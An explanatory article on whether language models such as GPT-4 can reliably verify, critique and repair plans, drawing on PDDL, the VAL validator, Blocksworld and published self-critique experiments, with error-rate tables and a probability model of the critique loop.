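# Can language models reliably verify or critique plans, and should they be allowed to overrule a planner?

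## What does it mean to verify or critique a plan?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding sequences of actions that lead from a given situation to a goal. Traditionally, this is done with a formal planner, a program that searches a written description of the available actions until it finds a sequence that works. People now also ask large language models, the text generators behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write plans, decide whether a plan would work, explain what is wrong with it, and repair it. When a language model's verdict conflicts with a formal planner's plan, someone has to decide whether the model may overrule the planner, meaning that the model's verdict or its own plan takes effect instead. Measuring how far to trust such verdicts requires an exact definition of a correct judgement.

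### States, actions and goals

Classical planning is the simplest version of the problem and a common testing ground for language models. It assumes that the planner knows the starting situation completely, that every action has one certain outcome, and that only the plan's actions change anything. A state is the list of facts that hold at one moment, and any fact missing from the list counts as false. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can be carried out, and effects, which are the facts it adds to the state and the facts it deletes. A goal is a condition on the final state. It usually covers only a few facts, and the rest can be true or false.

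Most planners read such descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced in 1998, mainly so that planners could compete on the same problems. A PDDL specification has two parts, as *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. The domain file lists the kinds of fact, the types of object and the actions with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the particular objects, the initial facts and the goal. One domain file can serve any number of problem files. Here is a typical entry from a domain file, for picking up a block from a table:

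```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (on-table ?x)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

`?x` stands for any block. The entry means that a hand can pick up a block if the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it, and the hand is empty. Afterwards, the hand is holding the block, and those three conditions are no longer true.

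### Three plans for one problem

Blocksworld is a toy domain with a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, unstack a block from another, and stack a block on another. In one example, block A sits on block B, B and C are on the table, and the goal is to have B on C.

A good plan is to unstack A from B, put A down, pick up B, and stack B on C. Following it by hand means writing out the state after every step:

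| Action | Preconditions (all true when the action begins) | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A on B; B and C on table; A and C clear; hand empty |
| Unstack A from B | A on B; A clear; hand empty | Hand holds A; B and C on table; B and C clear |
| Put A down | Hand holds A | A, B and C on table; all three clear; hand empty |
| Pick up B | B on table; B clear; hand empty | Hand holds B; A and C on table; A and C clear |
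| Stack B on C | Hand holds B; C clear | B on C; A and C on table; A and B clear; hand empty |

Every action finds its preconditions true, and the last state contains the fact "B on C". The plan is valid.

A planner might skip moving A and propose only two steps: pick up B, then stack B on C. This plan fails at the first step because A is still on B, and B must be clear before it can be picked up. The second step can't be carried out either, because the hand isn't holding B.

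If we cut the last action from the good plan, the hand unstacks A, puts it down, picks up B and stops. Each step is legal, so the plan is executable, but it ends with B in the air and the goal unmet. A reader who looks only for illegal moves will accept the plan.

*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reproduces the textbook definitions behind these verdicts. A plan is executable if each action's preconditions hold in the state that the previous actions produced. It is valid if it is executable and the goal holds in the final state. Neither property depends on length or elegance, so a plan that first lifts C, puts it back and then does everything above is still valid, and a judge who calls it invalid is wrong.

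### The checking procedure and VAL

The hand calculation generalises to a short algorithm:

1. Set the current state to the initial state.
2. Take the next action. If one of its preconditions is false in the current state, stop and reject the plan. The action and its unmet precondition are the reason.
3. Otherwise remove the facts that the action deletes and then insert the facts that it adds. If s is the old state, the new one is s′ = (s − deletes) ∪ adds.
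4. Return to step 2 until no actions remain.
5. Compare the final state with the goal. Accept the plan if every goal condition holds; otherwise reject it and give the unmet conditions as the reason.

The procedure goes through the plan once without searching, which is partly why many people expected language models to judge plans better than they write them.

The standard program for this job is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). Its developers built it for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand of the competitors' plans. In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. A verbose mode lists the failed actions, and another feature works out what would have to change. If an action needs several facts and one of them is false, VAL names only that one. Howey, Long and Fox give the example of a factory machine with a complicated start condition, where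 the plan fails only because nobody switched the machine on. For the impatient Blocksworld plan, the advice would amount to "make B clear".

Such advice identifies the condition to satisfy, but generally not which action would make B clear or what else that action might disrupt. Howey and colleagues note that turning the advice into a repair is, in the worst case, equivalent to planning.

A verifier is sound if it never accepts an invalid plan. A program that rejected every plan would be sound but useless, so experimenters who use VAL to check plans also rely on it to accept valid ones. Both properties are relative to a particular interpretation of PDDL, and for VAL the evidence for them is long use more than proof. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, constructed invalid plans that VAL accepts. In their example, an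 action requires the fact P(OA, OB), and VAL treats P(O, AOB) as a match, presumably because the argument names in each fact run together into the same string of letters. They also found that VAL sometimes rejects a valid plan if one of its actions has no preconditions, and that it crashed on 111 instances from past competitions.

The false match is probably not much of a worry for anyone who relies on VAL in simple domains. It did not show up on the competition problems, and blocks with one-letter names seem to leave no room for it. Abdulaziz and Lammich also wrote their own validator and proved it correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, although the part that reads the PDDL files remains unproved. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, extended the work to plans whose actions take time and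 overlap, and their validator agreed with VAL on every test case. They object instead that VAL's C++ code is hard to inspect, when a validator should earn trust by being much simpler than the planner it checks.

### The same check on other problems

Planning is one of several tasks on which researchers compare a model's judgement with a program's. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, chose two other tasks because a program can generate or check them at will and because neither has a short list of possible answers.

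In graph colouring, the solver is given a set of points, some joined by lines, and a number of colours, and must colour each point so that no line joins two points of the same colour. For example, suppose there are three colours and four points, with lines 1–2, 2–3, 1–3 and 3–4. Colouring the points red, green, blue and red, in that order, is correct, but changing the last point to blue is not, because line 3–4 would then join two blue points. The checker loops through the lines and compares the colours at the two ends of each.

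In the Game of 24, the solver must make 24 from four given numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and parentheses. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, the expression 1 × 1 × 4 × 6 works, while 1 + 1 + 4 + 6 equals 12. Stechly and colleagues used SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, to evaluate each proposed expression and compare the result with 24. A complete check also confirms that the expression uses each given number exactly once.

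Verifying a plan requires tracking the state after each action, because whether the third action is legal depends on what the first and second did. A mistake in tracking can invalidate every later step of the check. In a graph colouring, by contrast, a verifier can check the edges in any order, and a mistake on one doesn't affect the others.

Stechly and colleagues also used Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld that keeps the same logic but replaces the names of actions and facts with unrelated words. For instance, the action "succumb" requires a fact called "pain". The new names don't affect VAL's verdicts, but a language model that relies on what it has read about blocks and tables can no longer use that knowledge.

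### Verdict, critique and revision

Researchers often study judgement in a self-critique loop, in which one model proposes a plan, then judges and revises it until it accepts the plan or runs out of rounds. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) sets the limit at 15 rounds. Besides proposing a plan, the model has three jobs, which Stechly and colleagues measure separately.

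Binary verification means judging a plan valid or invalid without giving reasons, while a critique states what is wrong with it. Suppose block A is on block B and the plan is "pick up B, stack B on C". The correct verdict is "invalid", and the correct critique is that B cannot be picked up because A is on top of it. A third task is to use the critique to repair the plan, here by adding "unstack A from B" and "put A down" before the existing steps.

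A model can do one of these well and fail at another. It might correctly reject the plan but give a false critique, blaming C, which is clear. A revision based on that critique would try to fix a problem that does not exist. Or the model might see that A is in the way and move A onto C. This frees B, as the critique required, but covers C, so the final step fails. Using a critique therefore requires the ability to plan, for the reason Howey and colleagues gave about VAL's own advice.

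Experimenters separate verification, critique and plan writing by giving some of these jobs to a program. If VAL supplies both the verdict and the critique, any remaining failure must come from the model that writes and revises the plans. The experimenter can then vary the feedback, telling the model only that the plan was wrong, identifying the first error, or listing all the errors. In planning, "all the errors" needs careful definition, because after an impossible action there is no next state in which to look for more. Valmeekam and colleagues listed every action with a precondition that nothing in the plan satisfies, together with the unmet goals. To test critique writing on its own, Stechly and colleagues gave the model specially prepared solutions and used a script to compare its critiques with those of the sound verifier.

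### Counting a judge's mistakes

A verifier makes a false positive error when it accepts an invalid plan and a false negative error when it rejects a valid one. The false positive rate is the share of invalid plans that it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of valid plans that it rejects.

Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, judge 500 plans for Mystery Blocksworld, and compared its verdicts with VAL's. Their published fractions give these counts:

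| | Valid plans | Invalid plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 accepts | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4 rejects | 100 | 395 | 495 |
| Total | 103 | 397 | 500 |

GPT-4 gave the right verdict on 398 of 500 plans, an accuracy of 79.6%. Because 397 of the plans were invalid, calling every plan invalid would have scored 79.4%. GPT-4 accepted 2 of the 397 invalid plans, a false positive rate of 0.5%, and rejected 100 of the 103 valid ones, a false negative rate of 97.1%. Its false positive rate was low because it rejected almost every plan. If valid and invalid plans had counted equally, it would have scored about 51%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

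A verifier's error rate also depends on the choice of denominator. In the experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 judged 100 ordinary Blocksworld plans, of which 55 were valid. It accepted 54 of the valid plans and 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so its false positive rate was 84%. Someone who wants to know how likely an accepted plan is to be invalid needs a different figure. GPT-4 accepted 92 plans in all, and 38 of those, or 41%, were invalid. This second figure would change if the share of valid plans changed, even if the judge's skill stayed the same.

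These 100 plans were the final plans of a self-critique loop, which stops as soon as the judge accepts one. The loop replaced invalid plans that GPT-4 had rightly rejected in earlier rounds, so they weren't counted. The 84% fairly describes the loop's output, but it probably overstates how often GPT-4 would accept an invalid plan picked at random.

### A valid plan can still fail

All these verdicts compare a plan with a domain model, but they don't test whether the model is accurate. Suppose that a household robot has an action "take milk from fridge" with two preconditions: the milk is in the fridge and the robot's hand is empty. The model omits a third precondition, that the fridge door is open. A formal planner finds a plan in which the robot drives to the fridge, takes the milk and brings it to the table. VAL correctly accepts the plan because it satisfies every condition in the model,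 but when the robot carries it out, its hand hits the closed door.

The failure here is in model adequacy, which means that the domain model and the stated goal match the real situation and what the user wants. The planning community has narrower terms for parts of this. ICAPS's *Knowledge Engineering in Planning* (2017), a set of slides from the main conference on automated planning, calls a model complete if, roughly, its solutions are also solutions in the real world and vice versa. The slides use "adequacy" only for whether the modelling language can express the requirements. The wider sense used here covers both, as well as whether the stated goal is the right one.

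*Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning* (2024) treats missing preconditions, missing object properties and missing objects as separate kinds of gap in a planning model. The gaps are connected, because a model that doesn't represent whether doors are open or closed cannot contain a precondition about it. According to *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, undeclared objects or missing initial facts can make a problem invalid or unsolvable, and the planning software then raises an error. A missing precondition is harder to notice because it makes plans easier to find, so the software raises no error.

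Catching an error in a domain model requires something outside that model. *LODGE* (Kienle, Arenz and colleagues, 2025) runs the planned steps in a simulator and corrects the domain model where the two disagree. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) uses VAL to test plans already known to be good against a domain model that a language model wrote. If such a plan fails, the fault must lie in the domain model, perhaps in a wrong precondition or a missing effect. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) has a planner solve PDDL that a language model wrote, then uses VAL to check the resulting plan against the original, correct files, so a plan that is valid under the generated PDDL can still fail.

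Such gaps appear to be common where language models or cameras supply the description. *UniDomain* (2025) presents a system that learns PDDL domains from recordings of robots at work. Of the failures that occurred during planning, 13.3% came from a misread goal, 53.4% from a wrong initial state caused by vision errors, and 33.3% from missing actions or predicates. These percentages would fit as few as 15 failures, so the exact split means little. Still, checking the plan against the robot's own description would have caught none of these faults. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites one benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL had the right meaning.

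Judging a domain model is also a different task from judging a plan, and a language model that is good at one may not be good at the other. In a preliminary experiment for *Text2World* (2025), a language model checked PDDL domains against their natural-language descriptions for semantic errors, such as a missing precondition on an "unlock-door" action. It was 55.0% accurate, close to chance.

The distinction also affects error counts. If a language model rejects the milk plan because the fridge door is shut, a referee that checks plans only against the domain model will count this as a false negative, even though the objection is correct about the kitchen. This cannot happen in Blocksworld, because nothing in that world is missing from the domain model.

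## What did the first experiments on self-critique find?

### History: the optimism of 2023

In early 2023, several research groups reported that language models could improve their own answers by criticising and rewriting them. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, comment on it and revise it, up to four times. The average gain was about 20 percentage points over seven tasks, several of which were matters of taste, such as making a chat reply more engaging. On school mathematics, where each problem has one right answer, the gain was at most 0.2 points. The models rarely identified mistakes in their mathematics, and ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" on 94% of the answers. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a model write down lessons from a failed attempt and read them before the next one. Their system solved 91%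 of the short programming exercises in HumanEval, compared with the previous best of 80% by GPT-4, and completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text game called AlfWorld. In a third test, on questions about Wikipedia articles, a program compared each attempt with the true answer, so the model did not have to judge whether it had failed.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that many such gains came from help of that kind. On a sample of 200 school maths problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at the first attempt. When an answer key stopped it from revising correct answers, self-correction raised the score to 97.5%. Without the key, two rounds of self-correction lowered it to 89.0%. Huang and colleagues also found unfair comparisons in earlier work. Debates between copies of a model had looked effective because the debaters produced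 more answers than the baseline. When both used nine answers, debate scored 83.0% and a majority vote scored 88.2%. In another case, the first prompt had left out part of the task, which the feedback prompt then supplied. A clearer first prompt scored 81.8% without self-correction, and adding self-correction reduced that to 75.1%.

These tasks were not ideal for testing self-critique, because GPT-4 already solved most of the maths problems and a model can improve on multiple-choice questions just by switching answers. Planning problems avoid both difficulties.

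### GPT-4 judges its own plans

Valmeekam and colleagues generated 100 random Blocksworld problems and used GPT-4 both to write the plans and to judge them. The planning prompt contained an English description of the domain, one solved example and the new problem. The judging prompt contained the description, the problem and the proposed plan, but no example, and GPT-4 could give its objections in any form. Those objections went into the next planning prompt. VAL graded the loop's final plan. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4's first attempt alone and ran the same loop with VAL as the judge.

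| Judge | Problems solved | Average number of plans per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 40 of 100 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 55 of 100 | 3.48 |
| VAL | 88 of 100 | 4.18 |

In the study's table, self-critique scores 15 points higher than a single attempt, and only the sound verifier scores higher. With 100 problems in each condition, this gain is roughly twice the standard error, so it is probably real. People still often cite the study as evidence that self-critique makes plans worse. Its abstract and that of the NeurIPS 2023 version, *Investigating the Effectiveness of Self-critiquing in LLMs solving Planning Tasks*, encourage that reading by stating that self-critique "appears to diminish plan generation performance".

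Extra attempts alone can't explain the gain, although Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that they might account for most of it, with GPT-4's judgement contributing little. If GPT-4's verdicts had been random and its later plans no better than its first, the loop would have ended on a valid plan about 40% of the time, however many plans it went through. So either the verdicts carried some information or the objections led to better plans.

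The loop still fell 33 points short of the version with VAL, mainly because GPT-4 approved invalid plans. Such an approval ended the loop in 38 of the 45 failures, usually before the rounds ran out. In eight cases, the loop ran out of rounds, seven times on an invalid plan and once on a valid plan that GPT-4 had rejected.

### How far does 84% overstate the error rate?

The 84% false positive rate covers only the final plan from each loop, so it leaves out almost all the invalid plans that GPT-4 correctly rejected.

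A hypothetical example shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of invalid plans, and the writer produces only invalid ones. The chance that the judge accepts a plan within 15 rounds is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. Someone who looked only at the final plans would report a false positive rate of 96%, even though the judge's true rate is 20%.

The average of 3.48 plans per problem, or about 348 plans in total, allows a rough correction. Fifty-five of the final plans were valid. If almost all the earlier plans were invalid, GPT-4 judged about 290 invalid plans and accepted 38, or 13%. That may be too low, because about 120 of the plans came from the eight loops that ran out of rounds, and some of these could have been near-copies of each other. Excluding those loops gives 38 of about 174, or 22%, which is probably too high because it removes only rejections. Both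 figures are rough estimates from published averages, but they suggest that GPT-4 accepted perhaps one in five or fewer of the invalid plans it judged.

### The opposite error in other tasks

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, ran a similar loop on colouring 100 graphs with 10 to 17 points each. GPT-4 coloured 16 of the graphs correctly with a single attempt at each, but only one with self-critique.

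This time the judge rejected too many answers. GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the 100 loops but never recognised one as correct. It raised false objections to 39 of them and replaced them with worse ones. The other counted as a success only because it came in the last round, so the loop ended before GPT-4 could replace it. GPT-4 approved only four colourings in the whole experiment, and all four were wrong.

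The larger study by Stechly and colleagues, published in 2025 but using a mid-2023 version of GPT-4, combined these two lines of work and added the Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld. In the first part, GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each type, with and without a self-critique loop of up to 15 rounds. In the second, it judged each proposed solution in a fixed collection once, which avoids the selection effect.

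| Task | Solved in one attempt | Solved with self-critique | Accuracy as judge | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 87.0% | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 72.4% | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 71.8% | 18.55% (64 of 345) | 15.5% (24 of 155) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 79.6% | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.1% (100 of 103) |

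The Blocksworld scores of 40% and 55% are identical to those of Valmeekam and colleagues, and the 2025 paper grew out of two workshop papers from 2023, so this row is probably the same run and not a replication. The row's accuracy figure also looks wrong, because GPT-4's 64 false positives and 24 false negatives add up to 88 mistakes on 500 plans, an accuracy of 82.4%.

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected about 96% of the correct solutions, so its low false positive rates there are not evidence of skill. A self-critique loop with such a judge discards correct answers and keeps going until it runs out of rounds. The loop lowered accuracy in graph colouring, where 16 first answers were correct. In Mystery Blocksworld only four were, and the fall from 4% to 0% could easily be chance, as could the two-point drop in the Game of 24.

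Self-critique helped on only one of the four tasks, Blocksworld. This was also the only task on which GPT-4 both wrote a fair number of correct solutions and accepted most correct ones. Its overall accuracy at judging solutions would not have predicted this result, because that accuracy was highest on the Game of 24, where self-critique did not help.

### One task, two false positive rates

The same model on the same kind of problem had a false positive rate of 84% in one study and 18.55% in the other. Selection explains part of the gap, and the choice of test plans explains much of the rest. Stechly and colleagues assembled their 500 Blocksworld plans from five sources, with 100 plans from each. An appendix gives GPT-4's verdicts on each group:

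| Plans | Number | Accepted by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared, valid | 100 | 78 |
| Prepared, with an action that cannot be carried out | 100 | 30 |
| Prepared, executable but missing the goal | 100 | 2 |
| Random actions | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4's own, valid | 55 | 53 |
| GPT-4's own, invalid | 45 | 17 |

GPT-4 accepted 18.55% of the 345 invalid plans, but this average is low because 200 of them were easy to reject: it accepted none of the random plans and only two of those that missed the goal. It accepted 17 of the 45 invalid plans it had written itself, or 38%. That rate is a better guide to its behaviour in a self-critique loop, where it judges only its own plans.

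The accepted invalid plans in the appendix table add up to 49, but the overall false positive rate in the headline result, 18.55%, is based on 64. With 49, the rate would be 14.2%. The difference doesn't affect the main point, but it means the 18.55% figure isn't reliable to two decimal places.

GPT-4's own plans split into 55 valid and 45 invalid, exactly the same split as the final plans in the earlier study. Stechly and colleagues describe them only as a sample of the model's output. If they are the same plans, GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones inside the loop but only 17 when it saw them again with a different prompt. The loop selected for plans that GPT-4 had accepted once, which would produce such a drop on a second check, though the new prompt may also have contributed.

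### Better feedback or more attempts?

Using a sound verifier instead of GPT-4 to check answers raised scores in all four tasks. Stechly and colleagues varied how much feedback the verifier gave GPT-4 to separate the benefit of accurate feedback from the benefit of stopping once an answer was correct.

They then removed the feedback entirely. In this version, GPT-4 received the original problem again and again, with no record of its earlier attempts, and the verifier picked out a correct answer if there was one. As a further check, they dropped the verifier too and took the most common of 15 answers, a method called self-consistency. The figures are percentages of problems solved, out of 100 for each task:

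| Task | Verdict only | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts | Most common of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 4 |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 did about as well with no information about its mistakes as with a full list of them. The most common answer scored no better than a single attempt, so the extra attempts were useless without a verifier to choose among them. The improvement from 16% to around 40% occurred because GPT-4 occasionally wrote a correct colouring, which a sound verifier always accepts.

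The 2023 colouring experiments support the same conclusion. Stechly and colleagues calculated that GPT-4 would have scored 40% if it had still written all the feedback but a sound verifier had decided when to stop each loop. This matches its score with accurate feedback, even though many of GPT-4's objections were false. They also gave it deliberately false complaints about pairs of points that were correctly coloured. By their measure, GPT-4 acted on 94% of the false complaints, and on 94% of the true ones when it received one at a time. It changed whatever the feedback named, whether or not there was anything to fix, and a local repair often left the rest of the colouring wrong.

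Independent attempts also cost less than a loop with feedback, where every new request repeats the whole history and the prompts keep getting longer. For the Game of 24, Stechly and colleagues compared independent attempts with Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method in which a search program explores partial answers that the model proposes and rates. The Tree of Thoughts paper had reported 74% on the same 100 problems. GPT-4 reached 70% with 150 independent attempts and a sound verifier, for roughly the same money as Tree of Thoughts.

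Blocksworld is an exception to this pattern. Stechly and colleagues write that there is "very little difference" between the levels of feedback, but in Blocksworld the score rises from 60% with a bare verdict to 87% when VAL names the first error. With 100 problems, that gap is far too large to be due to chance. The 87% score is also 15 points higher than the score from 25 fresh attempts. Valmeekam and colleagues had earlier tested GPT-4 on 50 problems, and it solved 74% with verdicts only and 86% with the first error named. Listing all the errors gave no further improvement. They too described the effect as minimal, which was fair for a gap of six problems but looks less so given the later result.

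GPT-4 could therefore use a correct critique in at least one planning domain. In Mystery Blocksworld, which differs from Blocksworld only in its names, VAL's messages didn't help at all, perhaps because GPT-4 needed its knowledge of blocks to turn "B is not clear" into a repair. But scores were so low in every column that the experiment could hardly have detected a modest benefit.

In three of the four tasks, nearly all the gain came from repeated attempts and a reliable way to tell when an attempt had succeeded. In Blocksworld, accurate criticism produced a further gain. None of the four results supports letting GPT-4 decide when to stop if a sound verifier is available.

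### How much depended on the prompt

The main experiments asked GPT-4 for a verdict with little or no reasoning first. Stechly and colleagues repeated them with prompts that told it to work through the check step by step before answering, and the results changed a good deal:

| Task | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved with self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% → 0.2% | 20.7% → 4.3% | 3% → 32% |
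| Graph colouring | 6.5% → 10.7% | 95.8% → 60.2% | 2% → 0% |
| Blocksworld | 18.55% → 7.6% | 15.5% → 23.9% | 55% → 53% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% → 3.2% | 97.1% → 72.8% | 0% → 5% |

With the new prompt, the self-critique loop in the Game of 24 went from useless to within six points of the version with a sound verifier. However, GPT-4 wrote 17 times as much text, and the cost of verification more than doubled. The loop gained little or nothing elsewhere. In Blocksworld, the prompt led GPT-4 to accept fewer bad plans but also reject more good ones, and the number of problems solved hardly changed.

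A single change of wording could thus reverse the result on one task out of four. Generalizing from these studies to self-critique as a whole, or even to GPT-4 as a whole, is risky because the experimenters tried only a few prompts and every result comes from one 2023 model. We can't tell from these data whether models that reason at length before they answer would behave more like GPT-4 did on the Game of 24, or would still fail on tasks where working step by step didn't help it.

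The samples are also small. With 100 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and with 50 problems the margin is about 14. Sampling error could explain most of the differences between neighbouring columns, but not the large ones, such as 55% against 88% in Blocksworld or 2% against 38% in graph colouring.

Neither study tested GPT-4 as a reviewer of a formal planner's output. The closest evidence comes from 100 valid plans that Stechly and colleagues prepared for the Blocksworld test. GPT-4 rejected 22 of them, but only 2 of the 55 valid plans it had written itself. Its record on its own plans may therefore understate how often it would wrongly reject plans from another source.

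## How can checking its own work make a model's plans worse?

A self-critique loop can lower accuracy in two ways. The judge may accept invalid plans more readily than valid ones, or its false objections may lead the planner to replace a good plan with a worse one. A simple probability model of the loop shows how much the first can lower accuracy, and comparing its predictions with GPT-4's results gives some idea of the second's effect.

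### A model of the loop

Let p be the chance that a proposed plan is valid, t the chance that the judge accepts a valid plan (one minus the false negative rate), and f the chance that it accepts an invalid one (the false positive rate). We assume for now that all three stay the same for every problem and round.

In any round, the loop ends on a valid plan with probability pt and on an invalid one with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted plans that are valid is therefore

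pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a share p of a model's proposed plans are valid, and its judge accepts valid plans at rate t and invalid plans at rate f. The odds that an accepted plan is valid are then t/f times the odds for a fresh proposal, so the share of valid plans among those accepted exceeds p only if t exceeds f. A judge that accepts half of the valid plans and half of the invalid ones leaves the share at p.

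If the judge rejects every plan, the loop runs out of rounds and hands in the last one. Write a for the chance of an acceptance in one round, pt + (1 − p)f. With a limit of N rounds, the chance that the final plan is valid is

(1 − (1 − a)ᴺ) × pt/a + (1 − a)ᴺ × p(1 − t)/(1 − a)

The first term covers loops that end in an acceptance, and the second covers loops that run out of rounds. With one round the formula gives p, and with more rounds it moves towards the share for accepted plans. In this model, checking therefore does harm only if t is below f, in which case extra rounds increase the harm.

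### The predictions against GPT-4's results

In Blocksworld, GPT-4 wrote a valid plan 40% of the time, and it accepted 84.5% of valid plans and 18.6% of invalid ones. Each round therefore has a 0.40 × 0.845 = 0.338 chance of accepting a valid plan and a 0.60 × 0.186 = 0.112 chance of accepting an invalid one, so about 75% of accepted plans should be valid. The limit of 15 rounds hardly matters, because 15 rejections in a row would happen about once in 8,000 loops.

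In graph colouring, 16% of the model's colourings were correct without checking. The judge accepted 4.2% of correct colourings and 6.5% of wrong ones, so only 11% of accepted colourings should be correct. Because the judge rejects most colourings, 39% of loops should run out of rounds, and 16% of those should end on a correct colouring. Overall, 13% of loops should end on a correct colouring, three points lower than without checking.

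A sound verifier accepts every valid plan (t = 1) and rejects every invalid one (f = 0). GPT-4 paired with such a verifier fails on a Blocksworld problem only if it writes 15 invalid plans in a row, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁵, or 0.05%. The predicted score is therefore above 99%.

The observed scores were 55%, 2% and 68%. The same formula gives a prediction for every task that Stechly and colleagues tested, including the runs in which GPT-4 reasoned step by step before each verdict:

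| Task (predicted / observed) | GPT-4, short verdict | GPT-4, step by step | Sound verifier, 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 26% / 3% | 52% / 32% | 54% / 28% |
| Graph colouring | 13% / 2% | 39% / 0% | 93% / 40% |
| Blocksworld | 75% / 55% | 87% / 53% | over 99% / 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 5% / 0% | 14% / 5% | 46% / 9% |

All twelve predictions are too high, some of them wildly, so at least one of the constant-rate assumptions must be badly wrong.

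### Some problems never get solved

In the last column, the verifier makes no mistakes and GPT-4 gets no feedback, so neither a wrong verdict nor a bad critique can lower the score. The remaining possible cause is p. If GPT-4 had a 40% chance of solving each Blocksworld problem on each attempt, 15 attempts would almost never all fail, but they did on 32 of 100 problems. Ten more attempts raised the score by only four points. GPT-4's 40% average evidently combines problems it could solve easily with others it could hardly ever solve.

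A crude correction is to assume that GPT-4 can't solve 30% of the problems and has a 57% chance of solving each of the others on each attempt. This reproduces the 40% score on the first attempt and gives 70% after 15. The correction lowers the predicted Blocksworld score with GPT-4 as the judge from 75% to 60%. The observed score was 55%, and chance could explain the difference.

The correction doesn't fit all the results. It implies about 2.8 plans per problem and one or two loops in 100 that run out of rounds, but the 2023 Blocksworld study by Valmeekam and colleagues recorded 3.48 plans per problem and eight such loops. GPT-4's rejections seem to have clustered on particular problems, whereas the calculation assumes that each verdict is independent of the others.

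### The judge's error rates change with the material

The rates t and f came mostly from prepared solutions, but GPT-4 was more likely to accept Blocksworld plans it had written itself. It was also more lenient towards its own answers in the Game of 24. It wrongly accepted 10.4% of incorrect expressions overall, but when it checked 100 of its own expressions, it judged only 71 correctly. If about five of the 100 were correct, as its usual score suggests, it must have accepted nearly 30% of the incorrect ones. Changing only this rate halves the prediction for the self-critique loop, from 26% to 13%.

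The result for graph colouring with step-by-step verdicts is stranger, because the loop ended with no correct colourings. GPT-4 accepted 40% of the correct colourings in the test collection. At that rate, it should have accepted about six of its roughly 16 correct first attempts immediately, before any revision could spoil them. The rate probably didn't carry over to GPT-4's own colourings, since 100 of the 118 correct ones in the collection were prepared rather than generated by GPT-4.

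How often a model accepts its own answers also varies with the difficulty of the problems. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports this for two models based on Llama 3.1, Meta's open model family, on three sets of maths problems. The smaller model accepted 34% of its wrong answers on the easiest set, 24% on the middle one and none of 29 on the hardest. It also accepted fewer of its right answers on the middle set (82%) than on the easiest (90%). The larger model accepted all 385 of its right answers on the easiest set, but also 100 of its 115 wrong ones. Keeping only the answers it accepted would raise the share of right ones from 77% to 79%.

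### False objections spoil later attempts

If GPT-4 coloured the same graph from scratch each round, its fifteenth colouring would be correct about 16% of the time, as often as its first. A judge that rejected every colouring would then waste money but would not make the results worse. In the actual loop, only 2% of the final colourings were correct.

The likely cause is the feedback, because GPT-4 followed false objections as readily as true ones. Stechly and colleagues examined its verdicts on 500 colourings and found that in 256 of them it objected to a line that did not exist in the graph. In the Game of 24, its feedback often included a supposed solution, and one of these was (11 − 2) × 5 + 8, which equals 53.

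*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) offers a way to describe loops in which revision can repair or break an answer. It uses two numbers: CL, the chance that a right answer is still right after another round, and CS, the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Accuracy after each round is CL × (old accuracy) + CS × (1 − old accuracy). Over many rounds it approaches

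CS / (1 − CL + CS)

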